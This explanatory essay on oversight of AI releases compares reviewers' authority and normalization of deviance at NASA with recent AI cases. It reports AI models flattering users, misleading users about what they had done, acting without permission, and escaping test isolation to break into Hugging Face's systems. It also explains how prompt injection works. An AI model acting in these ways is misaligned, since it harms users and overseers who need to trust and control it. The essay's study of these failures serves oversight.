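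The New York Times published a fuller account in November 2025, based partly on interviews with employees. It reported that the update, called HH inside the company, did well in testing because users were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If that account is right, the testers had a fairly clear idea of what was wrong. OpenAI, however, said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

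The newspaper also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff they faced the greatest competitive pressure in the company's history, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This was months after the GPT-4o launch, so it can't explain that decision. But HH had done well on return visits, and a target for them gives managers another reason to trust that measure over a tester's impression.

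After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it could block a launch based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its release.

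OpenAI's promise was unusually specific about evidence, but the company didn't say who could block a launch, how many testers would have to be uneasy, or who could overrule them. Without those details, the next tester who thinks a model feels off still has to persuade the people who want to launch it.

### A launch that OpenAI did stop

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools that might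 be unsafe.

OpenAI shelved a new AI model that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by researchers inside the company.

They did so when delay was expensive. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that the decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to models from its rival Anthropic. The two companies had already disagreed in public about slowing down. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its work in August, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to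 carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI had probably learned from GPT-4o to some extent. By September 2026 it had tests for the behavior that worried its researchers, and in its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it had described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. But the GPT-6.1 Astra case is a poor test of the 2025 promise, because the researchers had measurements to support their doubts, and OpenAI didn't have to decide whether to act on unease alone when the test results were good.

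Using the previous model as the standard also has a weakness, because a new model can pass with the same faults. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, made unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but the institute still found the behavior concerning.

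Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that no private company should make it. The company had a strong financial reason to launch, and its competitors might not show the same restraint. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. This would relieve some of the pressure on internal reviewers. But a government assessor would still need help from people inside the company, who see how a model behaves long before it is ready for outside testing.

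### Reviewers inside and outside the product team

OpenAI had reorganized its own reviewers two months earlier. Its Preparedness team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covered the report and later added a response from a spokesperson, who said that OpenAI had not disbanded the team and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

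The two sides disagree about whether the team still exists, but they apparently agree that its work was divided by subject. TNW pointed out that the change came weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also came shortly before OpenAI slowed its next model because of that model's hacking abilities. The timing doesn't show that these events were connected.

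There is a good argument for putting reviewers inside product teams. They see problems early, when fixes are still easy, and they understand how the system works. TNW noted that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and then forget them. Many security departments have moved their staff closer to the engineers for this reason.

The argument against placing reviewers with the product team is that they work to its deadlines, become friends with its members, and often report to the same boss. Splitting reviewers up by subject can also leave nobody responsible for a danger that falls between subjects. When a central team approves a bad release, outsiders at least know whom to ask.

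Interviews with people who test AI systems support both arguments. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. They worked for technology companies, testing firms, universities and government projects. Eleven said testing began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes and a late launch.

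Some managers made it clear which result they preferred. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the "blue team", the people defending the system, win. Another tester's team got into a weather forecasting system and paused its sensors. The team's earlier fake disaster reports had amused managers, who thought they might make good publicity. But when it became clear that the defenders couldn't fix the weakness, the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop.

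The testers were often junior and outnumbered. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and on another the whole red team was four part-time interns. The people who knew most about the faults had the least influence. An engineer at an online shopping company said that competition also played a part. Market leaders could afford to spend more on security, she said, while companies trying to catch up concentrated on avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. Her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, so that regulators would target another company.

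Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development rather than only at the end, which would bring testers closer to developers. But one interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in predictable places and become less creative. The study is small, more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and it includes only the testers' accounts. It can't show how often managers suppress results, but it gives a good idea of how they do it without forbidding anything.

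NASA's arrangement may offer most of both benefits, because its technical authorities can work next to a project without depending on it for their pay or promotion. The insurer could have a reviewer sit with the team that installs new versions of the model, report to the chief risk officer, and change teams every two years. OpenAI's reviewers may have a similar arrangement if they work in product teams but answer to Jain. After the reorganization, they stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, or at least didn't prevent others from stopping it, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of the change.

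### How to tell whether the authority is real

An organization chart can give a reviewer a veto that nobody expects them to use. Counting how many objections changed a decision is more informative. If the insurer's reviewers objected to ten releases and none changed, something is probably wrong. Even if only a quarter of their objections usually succeeded, ten failures in a row would happen less than 6% of the time.

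A high success rate can also mislead. Suppose nine of the ten objections asked for clearer documentation and the insurer agreed to all of them, while the tenth asked for a month's delay and the insurer refused. The success rate is 90%, but the reviewers have never stopped anything. The insurer should keep a separate count of objections that would have delayed a launch or cost a lot of money. Reviewers may also have learned to raise only the objections they expect to win, so it helps to ask them which objections they held back.

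The cost of the most expensive objection that ever succeeded is a useful figure by itself. At OpenAI, that objection involved a flagship model. If reviewers have never delayed a firm's work by more than an afternoon, either its products are excellent or its reviewers have little power, and a board member should find out which. The board member should also check whether the firm cut the review budget after an expensive stop, because the remaining reviewers would then expect to be punished for similar objections.

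Launch and restart records show who decides in practice. When a manager overrules an objection, the records should include a name, a date and a reason written before the launch. Each restart should have a list of what had to change, signed by someone who checked. If the same manager stopped the system, decided it was fixed and restarted it within the hour, the rule about restarts isn't working.

The insurer can also test the release gate, just as it tests reviewers with planted errors. Once or twice a year, it could submit a version of the model with a known fault, without telling the reviewers or the launch team, while making sure that nobody can install it. This would show whether the reviewers find the fault and whether the launch team accepts their answer. If the gate stops all of the first five faulty versions, the insurer can be 95% confident only that it stops more than about 55% of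 faults like those. But if even one faulty version gets through after a reviewer has objected to it, that shows the reviewer couldn't stop it.

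## Preventing tolerated faults from becoming the accepted standard

A release gate can fail because the standard it applies has loosened. Suppose the invented insurer allows the model to get 5% of physical therapy claims wrong. An audit finds slightly more errors than that, but no customers have complained, so the claims department raises the limit by a fifth, to 6%. If it does this after every such audit, the fourth increase takes the limit above 10%. Nobody decided to double the allowed error rate, but a reviewer who then objects to a rate of 9% will hear that it is within the limit.

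This is normalization of deviance, the pattern that Diane Vaughan saw in the Challenger accident, which killed seven astronauts in January 1986.

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. The design specifications did not allow the gas to damage the rings, but such damage occurred on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In her chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan describes how the agency came to accept the problem.

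Engineers examined the damaged ring after the flight and calculated how much damage a joint could survive. The damage was below that limit, so they judged it acceptable and the shuttle flew again. Every safe landing seemed to confirm their judgment, and when more rings came back damaged, the engineers could compare them with damage they had already accepted instead of with the specification, which allowed none.

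Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, thought this reasoning was badly wrong. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way through a ring. But the rings weren't designed to burn at all, so Feynman took any burning as a sign that the engineers didn't understand the joint.

The warnings were also easy to discount. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which made engineers think they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage happened in such unusual circumstances that they didn't expect to see it again. Eventually damage became so common that it looked normal for the joint. The shuttle was still an experimental vehicle that came back from every mission with something wrong, so one more anomaly didn't stand out.

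NASA depended on Congress for annual funding and needed to keep to its launch schedule to get it. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but the schedule left no time for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. So uncertain warnings may be the most likely to be neglected under pressure, and most objections to an AI system's outputs are uncertain.

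Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure can hide a problem's seriousness from the people who could act on it. Before each launch, NASA held a four-level review that was open to everyone and deliberately adversarial. But senior officials relied on analysis from the project's own engineers, who had already concluded that the damage was acceptable, so all four levels approved that conclusion. NASA had cut its safety staff, who couldn't run their own tests, and an outside safety panel visited too rarely to notice. NASA's list of critical parts was so long that no single entry looked serious.

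### The launch-eve teleconference

The forecast for Challenger's launch on January 28, 1986, was unusually cold. The evening before, 34 people at three sites discussed by telephone whether to go ahead. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. It was 36°F at liftoff, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later.

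Years of accepted O-ring damage help explain why the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous. Everyone in the discussion was used to thinking of the damage as safe, so the engineers seemed to be the ones making a new claim.

They had useful data but didn't present it well. Their charts compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, and since one of the warmest flights also had damage, temperature didn't seem to matter. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300.

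The insurer's reviewers could easily make the same mistake by bringing a manager a folder of wrong denials without the correct ones. A manager who demands proof should give the reviewers access to all the claims and to someone who can analyze them.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems, the written advice against launching below 53°F, or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought the decision-makers would very probably have waited if they had known. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference before the launch.

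### Drift or gamble

*Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, summarizes the commission's less forgiving view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. By this account, they failed to prevent a predictable accident because they neither told senior officials nor acted promptly.

Vaughan had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers". She told Columbia Magazine that the original documents convinced her the commission had misunderstood the technical language NASA's managers used. Engineers and managers had accepted the damage together in formal reviews and recorded their reasons, which people who know they are gambling with seven lives don't usually do. The engineers and managers also had little to gain from such a gamble, since losing a shuttle would harm the program far more than a late launch.

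Some evidence is hard to reconcile with this account. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History* concluded that NASA minimized the joint problems in briefings and reports as they became more frequent and severe. Someone who plays down a problem to senior officials probably suspects that the officials would worry about it. Some engineers had also written memos about the growing damage before the accident, so not everyone had come to see it as normal.

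Charles Perrow, who developed the theory of normal accidents, objected that Vaughan replaced power with culture in her explanation. On his reading, the engineers said the launch was unsafe and managers who wanted to launch overruled them, so the engineers hadn't absorbed a shared belief that it was safe. Other critics worry that spreading the blame across an organization lets the people who made the decisions escape responsibility.

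The theory also works best in hindsight. Organizations accept many departures from their standards that never hurt anyone, and an experimental vehicle would never have flown if it had to be perfect. Vaughan's account explains how a dangerous fault can come to look harmless, but not how managers can tell it from one that really is harmless.

Vaughan's explanation seems stronger for the years before the accident, when engineers themselves kept agreeing to fly, and Perrow's seems stronger for the last night. The remedies differ too. If managers are gambling, a firm can deter them by requiring a named person to sign each decision. That won't help much when everyone sincerely thinks the fault is normal, because people will sign willingly. In that case, someone has to keep reminding them of the original standard.

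### Columbia's foam

NASA's specifications didn't allow foam from the fuel tank to hit the shuttle. But foam damaged the heat-resistant tiles on the first flight, in 1981, and it kept doing so until a piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing in 2003.

In her NASA (2006) chapter, Vaughan contrasts the foam damage with the O-ring problem. NASA had expected from the design stage to replace some damaged tiles after each flight, so it treated foam damage as maintenance from the beginning. There was no trail of memos raising concerns, as there had been before Challenger. This kind of fault is harder to catch because nobody argues about accepting a problem that is already classed as routine.

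After the foam hit Columbia, engineers had 16 days before the shuttle's return to make their case for satellite pictures. Getting them would have meant turning the shuttle, prolonging the mission and probably delaying a later flight. Managers believed the foam was no danger, so the delay was the only risk they saw. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that had hit the wing. He said "We were comfortable with it" and doubted that the foam had caused the accident.

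NASA made many changes after Challenger, and some of them were good. It created a safety office at its headquarters, for example, but did not give it the direct authority that the commission had recommended. Each space center kept control of its own safety staff.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes how the shuttle program then lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade and handed more of its safety oversight to contractors, while trying to meet a deadline for delivering part of the International Space Station. The board found that by 2003 the schedule pressure, silent safety staff and lack of concern about anomalies had all returned.

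The board expected the same thing to happen again. It predicted that NASA would be scrupulous for a while after Columbia, but that this energy would "inevitably dissipate over time". It therefore argued for changing NASA's structure rather than relying on people to stay alarmed, which led to the separately funded technical authorities.

### What a run of successes can prove

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The 3/n rule for clean checks is a shortcut for an exact calculation. If each flight has the same chance p of disaster, the highest failure rate still compatible with n safe flights, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes (1−p)^n equal to 5%:

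p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 24 flights without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of disaster is about 12% per flight, or one disaster in every eight or nine flights. A shuttle with a 4% chance of disaster per flight would have a 38% chance of completing 24 flights safely.

| Runs in a row without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
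| 24 (shuttle flights before Challenger) | 12% |
| 87 (shuttle flights between the two accidents) | 3.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Feynman found that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while many engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. It would take about 300,000 safe flights to support the managers' figure from the flight record alone. The record of 24 flights was compatible with the engineers' figure but couldn't confirm it either.

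These figures assume that conditions stay the same. The shuttle had never launched at 36°F, so arguably none of its earlier safe flights were relevant that morning. An AI system's conditions change much more often. If the insurer's supplier updates the model after 700 of 1,000 clean runs, only the last 300 count as evidence about the new version, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 1%. If the insurer then starts using the model for a new type of claim, it has no record for those claims.

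Someone also has to check the apparently clean runs for missed failures. If reviewers catch 40% of failures, 1,000 runs in which they noticed none are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.75%. The insurer makes 10,000 decisions a month, so about 75 of them could be failures of a kind nobody has seen.

### Unreliable outputs as the new normal

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay. He argued that companies treat the outputs of the large language models behind chatbots as reliable, even though everyone knows that the models don't always follow instructions. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his description of firms gradually relaxing their precautions or dropping human oversight "because it worked last time."

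Rehberger was especially worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads, and the model follows them. A firm might let a model read customers' emails and suggest refunds, with an employee approving each one. After a few months without trouble, the firm might let the model issue small refunds by itself, then larger ones. Rehberger argues that such a firm has mistaken the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison, a programmer who had been worrying about the same thing, wondered whether anyone would care before an attack caused a large, well-publicized loss.

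The comparison with the shuttle fits the refund example well, but the AI firm is worse off in one respect. Attackers look for systems with weak protection, whereas cold weather was no more likely on launches that NASA had stopped worrying about. The zero-failure calculation assumes that every run is drawn at random from the same conditions. Handling ten thousand ordinary customer emails without a failure therefore doesn't show how the model will handle an email written to fool it. The firm also becomes a more attractive target as it gives the model more power.

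The comparison is weaker in other ways. NASA had a written specification that ruled out O-ring damage, but many firms have never decided how often their AI system may be wrong, so they have no standard to drift away from. Vendors also say openly that their models make mistakes, and many customers use them anyway because the mistakes are easy to fix. A marketing team that accepts a clumsy first draft, for example, isn't normalizing anything dangerous. A firm can also test software thousands of times before anyone gets hurt, which NASA couldn't do with the shuttle.

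Rehberger's argument is strongest where a firm once required a check, has since dropped it, and can't cite a test that justified the change. A risk manager can find such cases by listing the actions that needed a person's approval a year ago and no longer do. For each one, the firm should be able to say what evidence persuaded it to drop the requirement. "We had no incidents" is acceptable evidence only if someone was looking for incidents and conditions haven't changed.

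### The warnings before OpenAI's security incident

OpenAI had a rule that its models must run certain security tests in isolation, without using the internet or communicating with one another. But in July 2026, during such tests, the models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organizations.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw unauthorized communication and forbidden internet access. This was the company's first clear sign of a problem, about six weeks before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the staff on call traced it to agents that were communicating without permission and decided that the evaluation didn't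 need to stop.

Another chance came in between, on July 4, when the models' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the weaknesses it knew about and had the service rebuilt. The tests then resumed. But the leaders of that response didn't know what the other team had seen in May, or how much the models' communication mattered. They treated the outage only as a security fault to repair, though it was also evidence of what the models were trying to do.

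Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until July 20, after a new alert.

Warnings are easy to dismiss when they are scattered across teams. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a test has a serious containment problem, and that each warning is three times as likely if the problem exists. A team that sees one warning should raise its estimate to about 14%, while a team that sees three independent warnings should raise it to about 59%. If three teams see one warning each and don't share them, all three can reasonably continue a test that any of them would have stopped had it seen all the warnings.

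Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard carries its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures. OpenAI told the Times that it takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for reporting them, but needs to improve faster.

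OpenAI's own investigation suggests that the two employees were right about monitoring. The company already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and used it on many training runs, but not on the evaluations in this incident. It estimated that the version it was running by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Acting on the emails still might not have prevented the incident, since the company might have added monitoring somewhere else.

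Employees' accounts also suggest that models' escapes from test environments had become familiar. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites an anonymous employee who told TIME that models had got out before and that staff always tried to patch the gaps. It also cites a Reuters report of earlier red flags. This resembles the shuttle O-rings, where each repair made the next flight seem safe but didn't fix the cause.

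Still, normalization explains only part of what happened. The June decision fits it best, because staff saw a forbidden behavior and let the test go on. The May sighting looks more like structural secrecy, since the people who needed the information apparently never got it. The executives' reply to the emails looks more like a deliberate choice to accept a risk to meet a deadline. The events from May to July took weeks, whereas NASA had more than four years to get used to O-ring damage. Anthropic and Meta both said soon afterward that their own models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing.

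OpenAI accepted some blame. Its technical report said that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post published the same day said they should have. The blog post's wording is more useful for anyone writing a rule, because it implies that the staff on call had enough information to stop.

The company said it was writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models above a certain capability use tools in training or testing. The 30-minute default described earlier also applies to severe alerts. Under that rule, the staff on call on June 27 would have had to pause the evaluation, because they had traced the alert to real unauthorized activity.

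### Making exceptions expire

Firms can't fix every fault immediately, so they need a way to tolerate some without forgetting that they are faults. An exception register lists every case where the firm has decided, for now, to tolerate a departure from a standard. After a bad update, the insurer's register might contain this entry.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Original standard | No more than 5% of physical therapy claims wrong |
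| Departure | 12 wrong in a random sample of 100 |
| Reason for carrying on | The supplier expects to fix the model within two months |
| Likely harm | About 45 extra wrong decisions in 60 days |
| Stopping limit | 15 or more wrong in the next random 100 |
| Accepted by | The claims director, by name |
| Expires | After 60 days |
| Who can renew it | A reviewer who reports to the chief risk officer |
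| If nobody renews it | Staff settle these claims by hand |

The expiry date in the last line is the most important part of the entry, because the model stops handling those claims on that date unless somebody makes a case for continuing. Without it, the fault would stay if everyone were too busy to discuss it. The original standard should stay in the entry however often the firm renews it, so that if the figure rises from 12% to 14%, people still compare it with that standard and not with 12%.

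A register also shows how small risks add up. Suppose the insurer tolerates 20 faults, each with a 0.3% chance of causing a serious incident in a given month. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 51%.

Exception registers become less useful as they get longer. People add entries to protect themselves, renew them by changing the date, and stop reading them, much as the length of NASA's list of critical parts made each item look less serious. NASA also had something close to an exception procedure for the O-rings. In 1985 the manager of the booster project at Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it for one flight after another. The commission found that NASA's anomaly-tracking system had no record of the constraint or the waivers. An insurer can guard against long registers and routine renewals by limiting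 the number of open exceptions and sending any that come up for a third renewal to the board.

Someone outside the team should decide whether to renew an exception, because the team that accepted the fault has a deadline to meet and has already got used to it. An outsider who reads only the team's summary will usually agree with it, so the reviewer needs to check some claims independently. Rechecking 100 claims for each renewal takes 150 hours at 90 minutes per claim. With five open exceptions, each renewed six times a year, the checks would take 4,500 hours, or about 6% of the review staff's time. With 20 exceptions they would take 25%, and the insurer would almost certainly start skipping them. The number of faults a firm can responsibly tolerate therefore depends partly on how many its staff have time to recheck.

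A reviewer will also get used to the same fault after a few renewals. Changing reviewers every year helps, as does asking each new one to read the original standard and the latest sample before seeing any earlier decision.

Near-miss reports can catch faults, like the foam, that never enter the register because nobody considers them exceptions. For that to work, the firm has to define a near miss as a departure from what the system was supposed to do, whether or not it came close to hurting anyone. OpenAI's staff saw such departures in May and June. A report should cover what the system did, what it was supposed to do, and what stopped the harm.

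When managers set a quota for these reports, employees report typing errors and slow screens to meet it, and the important reports become hard to find. The reports also become less useful when the firm files each one under the department that sent it. At the insurer, one person should read all the reports on the model every week, including those from the supplier, and have the authority to ask for a pause. That person could have connected the three separate warnings in the earlier calculation.

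The firm should also decide what counts as failure before it tests a system. People who already know the result and face a launch deadline can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a bad one. The Thiokol engineers proposed their 53°F limit the night before a launch, when it looked like an obstacle to the schedule. If NASA had adopted a limit months earlier, the managers who wanted to launch at 36°F would have needed a reason to break it.

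A fixed limit can become easier to meet even if nobody changes the number. The simplest way is to repeat the test. If a bad version of the insurer's model has a 20% chance of passing, and the launch team can repeat the test twice with new samples and keep the best result, that chance rises to 49%. Another way is to widen the category of claims being measured. If physical therapy claims fail at 12%, someone may suggest judging them together with all other outpatient claims, where the average is well below the limit. The test plan should therefore fix the sample, the category of claims and the number of attempts as well as the limit, and any retest should need the same outside approval as an exception.

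Limits sometimes need to change, because the first one may have been a guess. The insurer can allow a change if it happens between tests, has a reason that doesn't depend on the latest result, and leaves the old figure on record. Once a year, a board member could ask for a list of the current limits next to those that applied when the insurer first installed the model. If most have become looser, someone should be able to explain what the firm learned that showed the original limits were too strict.

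## Protecting people who object

Release gates and exception registers depend on people who remember the original standard and will defend it. A firm can lose these people when they resign in frustration or a manager fires them, and the colleagues who stay will judge from that what is safe to say.

### When dissenters leave

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) partly to explain why the state railway he had observed in Nigeria stayed as bad as ever even after trucks took a lot of its business. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained the loudest if they had stayed, were the first to switch to trucks. The railway's managers hardly missed the lost revenue because the government covered their losses.

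Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Loyalty is the attachment that makes people put off leaving and try complaining first.

The same thing can happen with employees. Suppose ten of the invented insurer's 40 reviewers are outspoken and each have a 5% chance each month of spotting a pattern of errors and raising it, while the other 30 each have a 1% chance. The chance that at least one of the 40 speaks up in a given month is about 56%. If the outspoken ten resign and the insurer replaces them with people like the other 30, the chance falls to 33%. The insurer still has 40 reviewers, so its staffing figures look the same.

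But people who could leave also have more influence while they stay. A manager who thinks only about money will give in to an objection if

chance of resignation × cost of replacing the person > cost of the change

If fixing the model costs $100,000 and replacing a reviewer costs $40,000, one reviewer's threat to leave doesn't give the company enough financial reason to fix it. If five reviewers each have a 60% chance of leaving, the expected cost of replacing them is $120,000, which is more than the cost of the fix. Replacing one well-known researcher may cost an AI company millions, so it has reason to listen even when that person objects alone.

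In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how strong a threat to quit can be. After the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. However, they were overruling a board whose job included overseeing safety, rather than objecting to a model.

Loyalty can also keep people in an organization too long. Hirschman discussed officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Lyndon Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to expect the objections, listened politely and carried on, feeling that they had heard both sides. If the insurer's managers come to see one reviewer as someone who always complains about physical therapy claims, they may give that reviewer's next complaint very little weight.

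### Safety resignations at AI companies

Jan Leike co-led a team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, saying that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike had joined Anthropic by the end of the month.

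Competition between AI companies means that a safety researcher who loses an argument at one can often find a job at another. This strengthens any threat to leave, but it also gives the researcher less reason to keep arguing. The industry as a whole may lose little when the researcher takes their skills to a rival, but the company with the problem loses someone who knew about it.

Moving to a competitor may not resolve an objector's concerns either. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Bot Mutiny mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both companies before he quit and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

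David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and called for safeguards like those at nuclear plants. In his essay, he wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture. He also wrote that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees. Fast hiring partly explains that, but it still means few people there can say how the company tested its models in 2023, or notice that a limit has changed since then.

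A public resignation can still achieve something if outsiders react. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticize it. He refused, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. The news outlet Vox reported on these agreements in May, and within days OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and began releasing former employees from the agreements. This clear success changed departing employees' contracts but not how the company tests its models.

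We can't tell whether OpenAI would have been more careful if Leike and the others had stayed. People who publicly explain their resignations are also a small and probably unusual group. A firm can learn more by asking everyone who leaves, including those who say nothing publicly, which concerns they had stopped raising.

### The Veterans Affairs claims tool

People can lose their jobs for raising an objection even when the objection succeeds. A data scientist at the US Department of Veterans Affairs says this happened to him. The department decides more than 1.5 million disability benefits claims a year, and many veterans wait a long time for an answer. The Federal Circuit's *Oral argument audio posted* lists his case as Oguntade v. MSPB.

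*Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that Oguntade joined Veterans Affairs in October 2020 as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, under a program that brings technologists into government, and was told to help shorten the wait. The department already had an AI tool for this, the Claims Attributes API. Its supporters said it cut three to five days from each decision and had saved $1.5 million in labor.

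Oguntade tested the tool and concluded that it made wrong predictions. In March 2021 he told his supervisor that the claimed gains "were not tethered to the truth". He then analyzed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases. In April he described the problems in a blog post that the department approved.

The department then put the tool back into use as a new version with the same underlying model. Oguntade took his concerns to the chief technology officer in May. By July the department had withdrawn the tool because its model probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer recommended ending Oguntade's contract. The department removed Oguntade, who had a performance rating of "Fully Successful", on July 7, 2021.

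The General Services Administration's success story *Using AI to reduce Veteran wait time for benefits claims* may explain why people believed in the tool. It describes a Veterans Affairs classifier with a different name but the same $1.5 million saving, so it is probably the same tool or an earlier version. The software matched what veterans wrote on their forms to a category, such as "hearing loss" for "ringing in my ears". It had processed 400,000 claims without human help, 24 times as many as before.

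Those figures could be correct even if Oguntade was right. They measure how many claims the software started automatically and how much labor that saved. If the software put a claim in the wrong category, someone would have to correct it later, and the veteran would wait longer. An employee who reports such a delay is disputing a number the organization has already advertised.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, dismissed Oguntade's appeal for lack of jurisdiction. On September 22, 2026, the Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal. The judges called his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported". They held that using an unmodified tool on live claims again could plausibly be an error serious enough to count as gross mismanagement.

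The court decided only that his appeal may proceed. At this stage, an employee must have taken the complaint to the government's Office of Special Counsel and must make allegations that would matter "if proven" (*Yomi v. MSPB*, Federal Circuit, 2025). Nobody has yet ruled on whether the tool slowed claims or why the department removed him.

Oguntade now has to prove his case on the balance of the evidence, the standard in the Federal Circuit's *Carroll-Harris v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2026). He must also show that his disclosures contributed to his removal. Veterans Affairs can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed him anyway. It might argue, for example, that it no longer needed a fellow to work on a tool it was withdrawing. The Department of Justice won this way against another employee in a case summarized in MSPB's *Case Report for September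 5, 2025* (2025).

A concurring opinion cautioned that the ruling should not discourage the department from experimenting to reduce its backlog, but added that the department "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns. Both points are fair. Trying a classifier that turned out to be wrong would have been an ordinary failed experiment, but relaunching it after an employee had produced evidence against it is much harder to defend.

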